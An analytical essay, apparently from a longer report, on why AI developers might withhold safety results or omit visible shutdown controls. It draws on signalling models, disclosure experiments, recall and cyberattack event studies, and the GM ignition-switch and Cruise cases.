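Once the audience believes the control removes more than 37.5% of the risk, a high-risk developer gains by installing it. But as more high-risk developers install it, the audience takes a missing control as a sign of low risk, which makes leaving it out more attractive. Some high-risk developers will therefore install the control, while others leave it out to pass for low-risk. If the audience believes the control removes 50% of the risk, about 43% of high-risk developers install it. They all install it only if the audience believes it removes more than 82.5%.

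The required credit depends on what the audience thinks of a product without a shutdown control. The figures below are for the case where the audience still sees a control as a sign of high risk.

| What the audience thinks when there is no control | Risk it perceives | Credit needed for a high-risk developer to install | Credit needed for a low-risk developer to install |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has never considered the risk | 0% | 92.5% | 99.7% |
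| It assumes the risk is low | 1% | 82.5% | 89.7% |
| It assumes the risk is average | 5.5% | 37.5% | 44.7% |
| It assumes the risk is high | 10% | None | None |

Developers have the least reason to show a shutdown control to people who are unaware of the risks, and more reason to show one to business customers and regulators who already worry about agents. A developer might therefore sensibly give administrators a detailed control panel but leave the stop button out of its consumer app.

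If the developer would lose 10 units in an accident, the savings of 0.08 and 0.8 imply that the control prevents four accidents in five. If the audience knew this and gave the control 80% credit, about 97% of high-risk developers would install it. Low-risk developers still would not, but each would lose only 0.03 units. Hidden risk therefore does little harm in this example unless the audience also underrates the control.

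Audiences could easily underrate a shutdown control because they usually cannot check that it works. Accident records may also mislead them. Bénabou and Tirole point out that managers offer the largest bonuses to the workers least likely to do the task, so an observer may wrongly conclude that bonuses don't work. If the most dangerous products get the most controls, a customer who compares accident rates could wrongly conclude that controls don't work either.

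Experiments on mobile phone radiation come close to measuring the effectiveness people credit to precautions, although the radiation has no established health risks. Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, asked 2,169 people in Germany and Greece to rate the danger of the radiation from 1 to 7, with and without precautions. People who had read only basic information gave average ratings of 3.05 with precautions and 3.90 without. Those who had also read advice on reducing their exposure gave 3.14 and 4.26. The advice raised the rating without precautions but did not significantly change the rating with precautions, general worry or trust in the authorities. If shutdown controls have the same effect, a developer that shows one would hardly alarm its own customers, but would make rival products without one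 seem more dangerous.

Explaining why a control works, in the hope of earning it more credit, could make the system seem more dangerous without it. In *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016) tested precautionary advice about phones in an experiment on 1,717 Australians. The advice alone did not increase perceived risk. Adding an explanation of why the precautions were effective made people think phones were more dangerous when used without them, which the researchers had not expected.

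The alarm is small across the wider research. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* describes a 2020 review that found precautionary advice had no significant effect on the perceived risk of this radiation in general, but slightly increased that of phones and base stations. Real audiences may therefore infer much less from a precaution than the audience in the illustration does. However, Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues note that earlier studies often found alarm when messages were brief or described measures that institutions had taken, such as stricter exposure limits. A developer's shutdown control is more like those measures than like advice to use a headset.

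### When a missing control looks negligent

Developers can be led by custom to install a control even if the audience doesn't believe it reduces risk. If every developer has one, the audience learns nothing from seeing it, but may assume that a developer without one is negligent and therefore high-risk. Car buyers would probably think the same of a manufacturer that left out seat belts. In the illustration, both developers then install the control, because the audience would put the risk at 10% for a developer that left it out.

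The same costs and risks can therefore lead to two opposite outcomes, depending on what the audience expects. Aghion and Hermalin rule out unreasonable expectations with a game-theory test called the Intuitive Criterion. It rejects an outcome if only one type could possibly gain by departing from it, and that type would gain if the audience recognised which type it was. In the illustration, the test rejects neither outcome, because both types of developer would gain by departing from the custom if doing so convinced the audience that their risk was low.

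However, the custom of installing controls is less secure than it looks. A low-risk developer gives up only 0.03 units of direct savings by dropping its control, whereas a high-risk one gives up 0.75. People who considered which developer was more likely to drop its control would guess the low-risk one, and would then take a missing control as a sign of low risk. The custom can survive if people object to a missing control for another reason, such as believing it shows general carelessness. It could also survive if large customers required controls in their contracts or courts treated a missing control as negligence.

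### When other people bear the harm

A simpler reason developers may underbuild controls is that other people would suffer most of the harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes an anonymous respondent describing the industry's incentives as "privatized profits but socialized harms". The respondent argued that developers stand to make trillions of dollars from AI that could automate the economy, but would never have to pay for a catastrophe that wiped out humanity.

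Less extreme accidents can also cost more than a company can pay. Trout (2025) discusses this "judgment-proof" problem in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explaining that a firm has little financial reason to prevent losses larger than its assets. He argues that market pressure works better for accidents that hurt a company's own customers than for those that hurt outsiders. Competition worsens the problem when developers race for market share, or when rivals can benefit from one company's safety research without paying for it.

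A developer may underinvest in safety even when its paying customers bear the harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, which bear the costs of accidents such as bad legal advice from a chatbot. The supplier invests in safety before it negotiates its fees, so it may receive only part of the value it has created and invest too little. The businesses tend to invest more than would maximise their industry's profits. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, but it shows that developers may underinvest even if nobody is hiding anything.

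Changing the illustration shows how this explanation differs from signalling. Suppose outsiders bear so much of the harm that the control saves the developer only a twentieth as much as before, or 0.004 units if the risk is low and 0.04 if it is high. Both amounts are less than the control's cost of 0.05, so both developers would leave it out even if the audience knew the true risk, and even if nobody could see whether the control was there.

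The best way to tell the two explanations apart would be to compare visible and hidden controls that cost the same and prevent the same accidents. Developers who fear what a control reveals will build the hidden ones and leave out the visible ones, while developers who neglect harm to others will leave out both. A stop button would suit the comparison, since developers have no good security reason to hide it.

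Another test would be whether a developer adds the control after an independent body publishes the product's true risk. If the developer had left it out to avoid making the product look dangerous, that reason would be gone and it should install the control. A developer that left it out because others bear the harm would have no new reason to add it, unless the publicity changed what customers or courts demanded.

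Developers are also likely to react differently to a rule requiring everyone to have the control, depending on who bears the harm when it is missing. In the signalling case, both types would be better off under the rule, by 0.75 and 0.03 units, because they would get the control's savings without revealing anything. Aghion and Hermalin stress that the parties to a contract bear the loss from signalling, whereas most earlier economic arguments for restricting contracts relied on harm to third parties. If the harm falls on outsiders, the same rule would cost developers money, and they are likely to oppose it.

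Greater liability would help in both cases, but perhaps not equally. When the control saves the high-risk developer 0.04 units, a small increase in liability would make it worth installing. When the developer fears that the control will be seen as a sign of danger, the saving would have to rise from 0.8 to more than 4.55 units to outweigh the damage to its reputation.

Both explanations could be true, but signalling cannot easily explain weaknesses that outsiders never see. Customers do not know how many engineers are on call at night, so a developer has no reputational reason to employ too few of them. Shortages of capacity to respond to incidents more likely result from cost, haste or neglect of harm to others.

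Developers have also publicly linked new safeguards to danger, which is hard to reconcile with the signalling explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out dangerous capabilities, and strengthened their safeguards as a precaution. Their published safety frameworks commonly tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, so omitting the safeguards could have looked like breaking a promise. Announcing them may also have been good advertising, because a model that needs protection against misuse is evidently capable. A control for halting an agent that ignores its instructions does not have this advertising value, because no customer wants an agent that needs it.

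## Laboratory experiments on withheld information

How much a company gains by withholding information depends on how suspicious its audience is. Laboratory experiments can measure that suspicion because the researchers assign the private information and so know what participants are withholding.

### A game of reporting or staying silent

For *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had 324 people, mostly undergraduates, play 45 rounds of a simple game in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each round, a computer paired a sender with a receiver and showed only the sender a whole number from 1 to 5. Both players knew that all five numbers were equally likely. The sender could report the number or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number to the nearest half.

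If the secret number was b and the receiver guessed a, the players earned these amounts in the experiment's currency:

Receiver: 110 − 20|b − a|^1.4

Sender: 110 − 20(5 − a)^1.4

The receiver did best by guessing the number correctly, whereas the sender wanted a high guess whatever the number was. The sender lost 29 units if the receiver guessed 1, earned about 17 if the guess was 2, and earned about 57 if it was 3. A sender with a 2 would gain 40 units by staying silent if the receiver responded by guessing 3, the average of all five numbers. In theory, unraveling should lead receivers to guess 1 whenever they see no number, so every sender with a 2 or higher should report it.

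Some participants learned nothing about the results until the session ended. After every round, others learned the true number, whether the sender had reported it, the receiver's guess and their own earnings.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 120 | 90 |
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
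| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| True average when the sender was silent | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess when the sender was silent | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| True average, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| Average guess, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |

Among people who kept the same role and got no feedback, 84% of silent senders had a 1 or a 2. Receivers partly understood that silence usually meant a low number and guessed well below 3, but their guesses were still about half a point too high. This made it profitable for senders to hide a 2, but not a 3.

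When Jin and colleagues asked senders afterwards what receivers had guessed when they saw no report, senders in fixed roles put the average at 2.27, which was almost exactly right. Receivers were less accurate about senders. They thought 27% of senders with a 2 had reported it, when 42% had, so they overestimated how many of the senders who reported nothing had a 2.

Most receivers were either close to fully naive or hardly naive at all, which fits the simple model of an audience split between naive and sceptical people.

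Multiplying the payoffs by ten did not significantly reduce receivers' losses, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the mistake. Experience as a sender did not help much either. People who had hidden their own low numbers still guessed too high when another sender stayed silent. In separate sessions with 212 people at New York University, Jin and colleagues found that guesses were too high by 0.45, compared with 0.48 in the matching Harvard sessions.

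### What people learned from feedback

Receivers who got feedback guessed 0.30 too high in the first 15 rounds and 0.03 in the last 15. Senders responded by reporting more of their 2s. Receivers in fixed roles without feedback did not improve, and their error went from 0.51 to 0.59.

People in the feedback sessions learned from surprisingly few examples, facing a silent sender only seven or eight times on average. But what they learned may have been narrow. At the end, they still believed that 32% of senders with a 2 had reported it, when half actually had. They seem to have learned to guess lower without working out what senders were doing. Jin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Li and Schipper in which people had trouble applying what they had learned to a version of the game with a different range of possibilities.

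General statistics did not work as well as feedback. After the 45 rounds, many participants saw how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number, but their guesses did not significantly change in the five rounds that followed. In a 2015 article for VoxEU, the three economists had recommended giving consumers this kind of information because early results suggested that it worked. The later results weaken the case for that recommendation. They also suggest that a league table showing which AI developers publish their test results might not make readers much more suspicious of those that don't. Readers may need to learn what particular companies have left out.

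### Telling the truth in a form that is hard to read

A company that is legally required to disclose information may still be able to choose how clearly it does so. Jin, Luca and Martin studied this choice in *Complex Disclosure* (2018), with 294 people over 30 rounds. The secret number now ran from 1 to 10, and the sender had to disclose it but could split it into as many as 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to it. The receiver had 60 seconds to add them up and guess the secret number. Afterwards, both players learned the true number.

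Most senders with a 1 or a 2 chose reports with the full 20 numbers, and most with a 9 or a 10 chose reports with a single number. Senders with middle numbers used long reports about a third of the time. If receivers had treated a long report as a sign of the worst possible number, unraveling would have made nearly every report short.

Receivers knew that long reports tended to conceal low values. When the researchers asked them after the game, they estimated that the value concealed in reports of 16 to 20 numbers averaged 2.5. The true average was 3.6, so they were too suspicious of such reports in general. During the game, however, their guesses for these reports averaged 4.2. They seem to have trusted their own sums and forgotten their suspicions. In an arithmetic test with similar sums, 42% of people thought they had answered all four questions correctly, but only 34% had.

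When the numbers add up to 1, a mistake in addition can only push the guess upwards, so some of the error needs no psychological explanation. A model of an unbiased receiver who makes ordinary mistakes in addition predicted guesses 0.71 too high for the lowest numbers, close to the actual 0.77. For middling numbers, it predicted guesses 0.18 too low, but they were 0.10 too high. The 2018 paper attributes this difference to overconfidence, while the abstract of the published version of *Complex Disclosure* says that receivers may instead have been naive about why senders chose long reports.

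Feedback helped much less here than it had with silence. Receivers improved somewhat, but senders also learned to exploit them. Reports used to hide a 1 grew from an average of 14.5 numbers in the first ten rounds to 16 in the last ten.

Long technical safety reports may have a similar effect, although this is an inference from an experiment about adding up numbers. A developer could report a worrying test result truthfully but scatter the relevant facts across several chapters. Readers who worked through them might be too confident in their own conclusion, even if they knew that companies sometimes bury bad news. A rule requiring publication would not prevent this unless it also required a clear summary.

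The comparison is partly unfair to developers, because length served no purpose in the experiment, whereas a report on a complicated system may need to be long. Participants also had to read alone and under time pressure. Outside the laboratory, a specialist can spend a week on a report and explain it to others. Redwood Research did something similar when it publicly criticised the training errors that Anthropic had acknowledged. Complexity is therefore most likely to mislead when nobody has the time or expertise to study a report and explain it.

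### Experiments that found more suspicion, or less

An older experiment gave the theory more support. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), in *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions*, set up small markets in which sellers knew the quality of an item and could either reveal it or make buyers bid blind. Buyers eventually learned to "assume the worst" about blind items, and unraveling followed. This agrees with what Jin and colleagues found when people got feedback. But the buyers were bidding against one another, and Jin and colleagues caution that auctions introduce their own biases.

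Naive audiences cannot fully explain silence, however. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) replaced the receiver with a computer that followed a fixed strategy, so nobody in the audience could be naive. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, note that unraveling was still incomplete. Some AI developers might likewise withhold results even from a regulator they knew would assume the worst.

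Farina and Leccese gave some senders in their experiment two secret numbers instead of one. They expected a missing number to be more noticeable when the other was disclosed, as when a company gives its sales figures for New York but not for Boston. Senders apparently expected this too, since they disclosed 33% of their 1s and 2s, compared with 17% when they had only one number. But receivers became no more suspicious, and after silence they guessed close to 3 in both versions, as if they had learned nothing from it. A developer that publishes its results on hacking might similarly feel obliged to publish its results on sabotage. That pressure would probably fade if the developer discovered that few readers noticed the missing results.

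A good reputation may make it easier to withhold information. In *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) gave receivers a public clue to the sender's secret. When the clue was more favourable, receivers guessed higher after the sender stayed silent, and senders disclosed less. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the clue, especially when it was only moderately reliable. A favourable outside rating could similarly lead an AI developer to disclose less, because customers would be more forgiving of what the developer left out.

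Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, found that senders profited from vague statements, which fooled the less sophisticated receivers. Allowing only precise statements made messages easier to interpret, but fewer types of sender disclosed anything.

*Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty* (Koch, Penczynski and Zhang, 2025) is the clearest recent challenge to the earlier experiments. Its buyers did not know how much information sellers had to choose from, much as outsiders do not know how many tests an AI developer has run. The buyers adjusted well to this uncertainty and, if anything, became more suspicious. Koch and colleagues conclude that naivety may be less common than earlier experiments implied, at least when the situation prompts people to look closely.

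### Who gets feedback about AI safety

Jin and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to work best for qualities that buyers discover soon after each purchase, such as whether a cereal is crunchy. They expect it to work less well for the cleanliness of a restaurant's kitchen, which diners rarely see. AI products have both kinds of qualities. A business will find out within days if its agent keeps deleting files, but it may use the agent for years without learning whether the developer could stop it in an emergency.

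People learn very little about the risk of rare disasters from years without an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a silent developer is equally likely to have a 1% or a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of avoiding one for ten years is about 90% for the more dangerous developer and 99% for the safer one. After ten years without a catastrophe, an observer who reasons perfectly should still think it 48% likely that the developer is the more dangerous kind. A less careful observer may conclude that the developer's silence was harmless.

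The public is therefore in much the same position as the receivers who got no feedback. It is worse off in one way, because every participant knew that the sender had a number and had chosen not to report it, whereas many users of AI products do not know there is anything to report.

Investors are more like the receivers who got feedback, because they regularly learn from company accounts whether their earlier optimism was justified. Farina and Leccese cite a study of American streetcar companies in the 1890s which found that disclosure increased with learning. But investors can learn little from accounts about a safety test that a developer chose not to publish, so those who are good at spotting hidden losses may be no better than anyone else at spotting hidden dangers.

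Regulators who can demand documents have the best chance of learning, because they can compare what a company published with what it knew without waiting for an accident. A regulator without that power gets little more feedback than the public does.

Journalists and researchers can point out a suspicious silence to others, which no one in these experiments could do. Even so, ordinary buyers may not become suspicious enough. Jin and colleagues cite research by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo on film studios, which tend to withhold their weaker films from critics until release. Audiences did not fully account for this, even though they can tell within a couple of hours whether a film is bad.

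The public usually gets feedback resembling the experiment's only when a developer belatedly admits something it had withheld. When Anthropic revealed in August 2026 that it had discarded three days of training in February, readers could compare six months of silence with what had happened. Receivers in the laboratory made several such comparisons in a single session, under fixed rules.

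## Product recalls and concealed incidents

A company that finds a defect in a product already on sale has much the same choice as the senders in the laboratory, except that customers may be hurt while it decides. It can announce a recall at once, or wait and hope that nobody else notices. Share prices give a rough measure of which choice costs the company more, but several decades of research on share prices have produced conflicting answers.

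Most of this research uses event studies, which measure the change in a company's share price around an announcement, minus the change in the whole market over the same days. If the shares fall 2% while the market falls 0.5%, the "abnormal return" is −1.5%, which researchers attribute to the announcement. Other news also moves share prices, so they average the results over many announcements.

### Investors' reaction to early recalls

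In *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?* (2009), Chen, Ganesan and Liu found that share prices fell further after proactive recalls than after passive ones, whatever the type of company or product. They studied consumer product recalls under the US Consumer Product Safety Commission between 1996 and 2007. Broadly, a recall was proactive if the company acted before anyone reported harm, and passive if it waited for injuries or pressure.

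Their explanation is that investors know less than the company about how dangerous the defect is. Investors assume a company would hurry only if it expected large losses, so they take a prompt recall as a sign of serious harm. An audience makes the same inference when it takes a stop button as evidence that a product is dangerous. Managers may anticipate this reaction. Research described in strategy+business found that companies took longer over preventive recalls than over recalls that followed injuries, possibly to protect their market value.

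The finding does not prove that any particular company would have done better by waiting, because an event study cannot show what would have happened if the same company had kept quiet about the same defect for longer. If companies hurry mainly when a defect is serious, investors are right to expect larger losses, and the company might have suffered them even if it had waited.

The pattern may also depend on the country and on how long share prices are tracked. *The Impact of Product Recall Announcements on Stock Market Reaction* examined 29 recalls by Chinese listed companies from 2002 to 2008 and found larger losses than earlier research had found in the United States. In China, investors punished passive recalls more than proactive ones. Liu, Shankar and Yun (2017), in *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls*, followed share prices for longer after 280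 car recalls between 2005 and 2015. According to MSI's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, they concluded that recalling voluntarily and making amends afterwards was best for the company's long-run value, though this may not persuade a manager whose bonus depends on this year's share price.

### The dispute over the size of the losses

Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether recalls cost shareholders much. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), Jarrell and Peltzman found that shareholders lost far more from car and drug recalls than the direct cost of repairing or replacing the products, and that competitors' shares fell too. On this evidence, investors were already punishing defects heavily, and a regulator might have little to add.

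Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls after correcting what they considered faults in the data and found little evidence of significant losses for either the carmakers or their rivals. Barber and Darrough (1996) again found a significant fall after car recalls. More recently, Guo studied 1,165 recalls by ten carmakers over about two decades and found a small average fall that was not statistically significant.

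The disagreement is partly about averages. Most car recalls are routine, and a minor repair to a few thousand vehicles hardly affects the value of a company that sells millions. The average loss can therefore be small even if recalls for lethal defects cause very large losses, which makes it a poor guide to how a manager whose product has a lethal defect would expect investors to react.

Researchers also disagree about how recalls affect rivals. Jarrell and Peltzman found that rivals lost value, but *Market overreaction to product recall revisited* (2004) found that the main competitors in both the tyre and car industries gained value after the recall of Firestone tyres fitted to the Ford Explorer. Investors probably expected drivers to switch to other brands. AI developers could also gain or lose after a rival's accident, depending on whether customers blame the company or the technology.

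### The cost of delay

Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues (2017) found that investors punished carmakers more the longer they took to issue a recall. Contrary to their expectations, they also found that carmakers took longer when the defect was more severe. Jayachandran offers two explanations in *Moore School research finds more severe product issues typically delay recalls* (Vath, 2017). Nobody inside the company wants to admit a serious problem, so information travels slowly, and a serious problem also takes longer to investigate. Delay is a reason for suspicion only when it comes from reluctance to admit the problem.

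Chen, Ganesan and Liu measured something different, which may explain why their result seems to contradict this one. They compared recalls made before and after people had come to harm. A recall made before any reported harm may be how investors first learn of a problem. Eilert and her co-authors measured how long a carmaker took to act on a problem already under investigation. Investors who know about an investigation can notice that the company is delaying. A company may therefore lose money by acting before anyone suspects a problem or by delaying once someone does.

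Delay can be measured better for medical devices, because US manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration when they became aware of a defect. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* examined 2,144 recalls by 50 companies from 2002 to 2015. Delay made share prices fall further, particularly for severe defects. Yet companies whose chief executives owned more shares recalled devices more slowly, and the difference was greatest for severe defects.

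Executives with the most to lose from a falling share price thus chose to delay, which appears to lower the price most. They may have misjudged how investors would react. But the researchers could study only delays that ended in a recall. If some companies waited and the problem never came to light, they avoided the loss and are missing from the data. The true average cost of waiting could then be much lower than the cost the researchers measured.

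*Before It's Too Late*, which tested a model of recall timing on car industry data, found that a company is more likely to consider delaying a recall when it notices the defect early, with most of the product's sales still to come. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) note that managers may also suppress voluntary recalls for fear of looking incompetent and harming their job prospects.

### Recalling in a crowd

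A carmaker can reduce the stock-market penalty for a recall by waiting for a rival to announce one first. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) describes a study by Kaitlin Wowak and her co-authors of 3,117 car recalls between 1966 and 2013. They found that 73% of the recalls came in clusters. On average, a cluster formed after 16 days without recalls, lasted 34 days, and contained 7.6 recalls after the first. The first company in a cluster suffered a penalty up to 67% larger than those that followed, and the penalty for going first grew with the time since the last cluster.

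Clusters of recalls alone do not prove that companies wait for a competitor to announce one first. The sample averages more than one recall a week, so some would cluster by chance, and carmakers that share a supplier may discover the same defective part at the same time. The larger penalty for announcing first does give companies a motive to wait. AI developers could have the same motive if the first to admit a new kind of failure attracts most of the criticism.

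Kumar, Steven and Guntuka (2025), in *Recall Campaign Timing*, found a similar advantage to recalling after competitors, although further delay helped less and less. They also found that taking a long time to offer owners a solution hurt the company, and that going first was better for sales. Customers may therefore reward a company for promptness that lowers its share price.

Wowak suggests requiring carmakers to report when they first learned of a defect, as medical device companies must. Investors and regulators could then distinguish a company that had just found a problem from one that had spent months waiting for other carmakers to announce recalls.

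### Cyberattacks that others revealed

Recalls show how long companies delayed, but the company usually announces the problem itself in the end. To study concealment, researchers need cases in which a company knew of a problem, said nothing, and was then exposed by someone else. Cyberattacks provide such cases because customers may notice fraud on their cards, or the hackers may publish what they stole. Afterward, the company often has to disclose when it first learned of the attack.

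In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) classified 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted 47 as withheld because an outsider discovered the attack after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. Companies disclosed another 143 before outsiders discovered them or at the same time, and dismissed the remaining 86 as immaterial after they came to light.

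| | Disclosed by the company | Withheld, then found by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 143 | 47 |
| Abnormal return after 3 trading days | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Abnormal return after 30 trading days | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Average severity, from 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |
| Average number of analysts following the company | 14.1 | 9.9 |

For a company worth $10 billion, the falls after 30 trading days amount to $72 million for a disclosed attack and $356 million for a withheld one. The gap may exist because companies hid the most damaging attacks or because investors punished them for hiding, and there is some evidence for both. The few companies that later estimated their losses put them at an average of 1.8% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones, but these averages come from only 13 and 19 cases. After allowing for such estimates, Amir and his co-authors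 still found that the shares of companies that had withheld an attack fell about 2.3% more than the damage explained.

They then tried to isolate the effect of withholding by using differences in state reporting rules. Companies incorporated in states with stricter rules withheld 12% of attacks, compared with 19% elsewhere. There was no sign in the results that withholding itself lowered share prices, but there were too few cases to be conclusive. The estimated effect on the three-day return was an implausible rise of about 20 percentage points, while the estimate for the longer period was negative.

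In 20 cases, a company waited at least two weeks to disclose an attack but still did so before anyone else, and investors did not punish these companies more than those that disclosed sooner. When an outsider discovered an attack more than two weeks after the company had learned of it, the company's shares fell by an average of 4.8%. A company that has kept quiet for a month may therefore still gain by disclosing an attack if it thinks someone else is about to reveal it.

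The study also offers a rough estimate of how suspicious investors must be before companies disclose. As in Dye's model, a company discloses if its own loss is smaller than the markdown for silence, which here is the chance that a silent company is hiding something multiplied by the average loss that companies hide. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the threshold, the threshold is twice their average:

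2 × 0.72% = 1.44%, and 1.44 / 3.56 = 0.40.

By this calculation, companies disclose attacks only when investors already think there is a 40% chance that they are hiding one. The figure depends heavily on the assumptions. Without the assumption of an even spread, the minimum is 20%, while using the companies' own damage estimates gives 69%. The calculation also relies on an uncertain number, because the average fall after disclosed attacks was too small to distinguish from zero.

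Other patterns fit the idea that companies hide what they expect to get away with. Companies that withheld attacks had fewer analysts following them and a worse record of internal financial controls. Withheld cases made up 33% of attacks at companies whose top executives held more shares and options relative to their salaries, and 23% at the rest. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) later found that insiders traded significantly while their companies were withholding attacks, and did so less where state law clearly required reporting. This trading is hard to reconcile with the common excuse that the attacks did not matter to investors.

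According to *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), companies probably conceal breaches mainly because lawsuits follow almost automatically once a breach becomes public. A company that hides a breach avoids these lawsuits unless somebody exposes it, and then it faces much the same lawsuits as if it had disclosed the breach itself.

### The General Motors ignition switch

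General Motors fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A jolt or a heavy key ring could turn the key out of the run position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and power steering and stopped the airbags from inflating in a crash. Drivers complained of stalling soon after the Cobalt went on sale in 2004, but GM treated the problem as an inconvenience and rejected early proposals to fix it.

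In 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version without changing the part number. GM's investigators were later puzzled that older Cobalts had more airbag failures than newer ones, because GM's records showed the same switch in both. The federal road safety regulator considered opening an investigation in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times.

A lawsuit revealed the change. Brooke Melton died in a Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, and her parents' lawyer hired an engineer who compared switches from different years and found that GM had altered the part. GM began recalling cars over the switch in February 2014 and eventually recalled about 2.6 million. Roddel reports that the defect was associated with 124 deaths.

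GM paid the regulator $35 million in 2014, the legal maximum at the time. In 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case, admitting that it had failed to disclose the defect to the regulator from the spring of 2012 until the recall. A compensation fund paid victims and their families about $595 million more. GM dismissed 15 employees, but prosecutors charged no individuals.

Deliberate concealment explains only the last part of this history. An inquiry led by the lawyer Anton Valukas found that GM's engineers failed for years to understand that the switch disabled the airbags, and that committees passed the problem around without anyone taking responsibility for it. A duty to report known defects would have achieved little in those years, because GM first needed people with the authority and curiosity to find out what was wrong.

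### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, a driverless-car company that GM controlled, kept a secret for a much shorter time. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise told journalists about the first driver and showed some of them footage that ended before the dragging. Its staff met regulators the next day, intending to play the full video and rely on it to show what had happened. They did not mention the dragging, and poor internet connections in some meetings prevented officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to the federal regulator.

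California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It obtained the full video and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership, hostility toward regulators and a preoccupation with showing that the human driver had caused the crash.

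Cruise later paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission and $1.5 million to the federal regulator. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which was trivial compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits was far more serious. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its workforce. GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition, so the concealment was probably only one cause of the closure.

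Cruise had little chance of hiding that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian, because rescuers found her under the car and the car had recorded the incident. It also had little to gain from hiding it. A human driver had caused the initial collision, and regulators might have treated the dragging as a software problem to fix if Cruise had reported it frankly. GM's ignition switch defect was easier to hide because a crash in which the airbags didn't deploy looked like an ordinary crash until someone took the switch apart.

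### When hiding pays

Suppose prompt disclosure costs a company D, exposure by somebody else costs it F, and the chance of exposure is q. If the company cares only about money, hiding pays when

q × F < D.

Amir and his co-authors found that, after 30 trading days, share prices had fallen 0.72% when companies disclosed attacks (D) and 3.56% when withheld attacks were exposed (F). On these figures, a company gains by hiding an attack if the chance of exposure is below 20%. The withheld attacks were probably worse than the disclosed ones, so disclosing them would have cost more than 0.72%, and a company could gain by hiding them even at a higher chance of exposure. Fines and better detection would make hiding attacks less attractive.

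The real chance of exposure may be well below 20%. Amir and colleagues compared publicly known breaches with anonymous records from security firms' investigations of attacks. About 38% of the breaches at information companies were publicly known, roughly eight times the average rate, which implies about 5% across all industries. Many of the breaches that weren't publicly known were probably small or involved private companies. The 5% also includes breaches that companies disclosed themselves, so outsiders exposed a smaller share.

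This arithmetic helps reconcile the research on recalls. Companies can still have a reason to conceal incidents even if investors severely punish those that are caught, provided exposure is rare. The executive deciding whether to disclose may also expect to leave before the truth comes out, in which case the penalty, F, falls on someone else. For an AI developer, the chance of exposure, q, is probably lowest when an incident harms no one outside the company.

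Share prices are an incomplete measure of D and F. They reflect what investors expect the company to lose, so they include harm to other people only if investors expect the company to pay for it or lose customers over it. They can also be wrong at first. The Firestone study found that investors initially overreacted to the recall and corrected themselves as they learned the actual costs, so a study covering only the first three days would have exaggerated the loss.

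Event studies also work badly for companies like Cruise, which had no publicly traded shares of its own. An event study could detect an incident at Google DeepMind only if the incident moved the share price of Alphabet, DeepMind's much larger parent. Event studies also cannot include incidents that companies have kept secret.

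## Warning labels and visible safety features

Share prices show how investors react after a product has failed, but customers usually see a warning or safety feature before anything has gone wrong. Customers' reactions are therefore a better test of the idea that a visible shutdown control makes a product look dangerous. Executives have acted on versions of this idea for decades, and critics have suspected regulators of doing the same.

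### Seat belts and the 1956 Ford

Nash Motors fitted seat belts to 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that owners had used only 1,000 of them. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, describes how carmakers cited this as proof that customers did not want belts.

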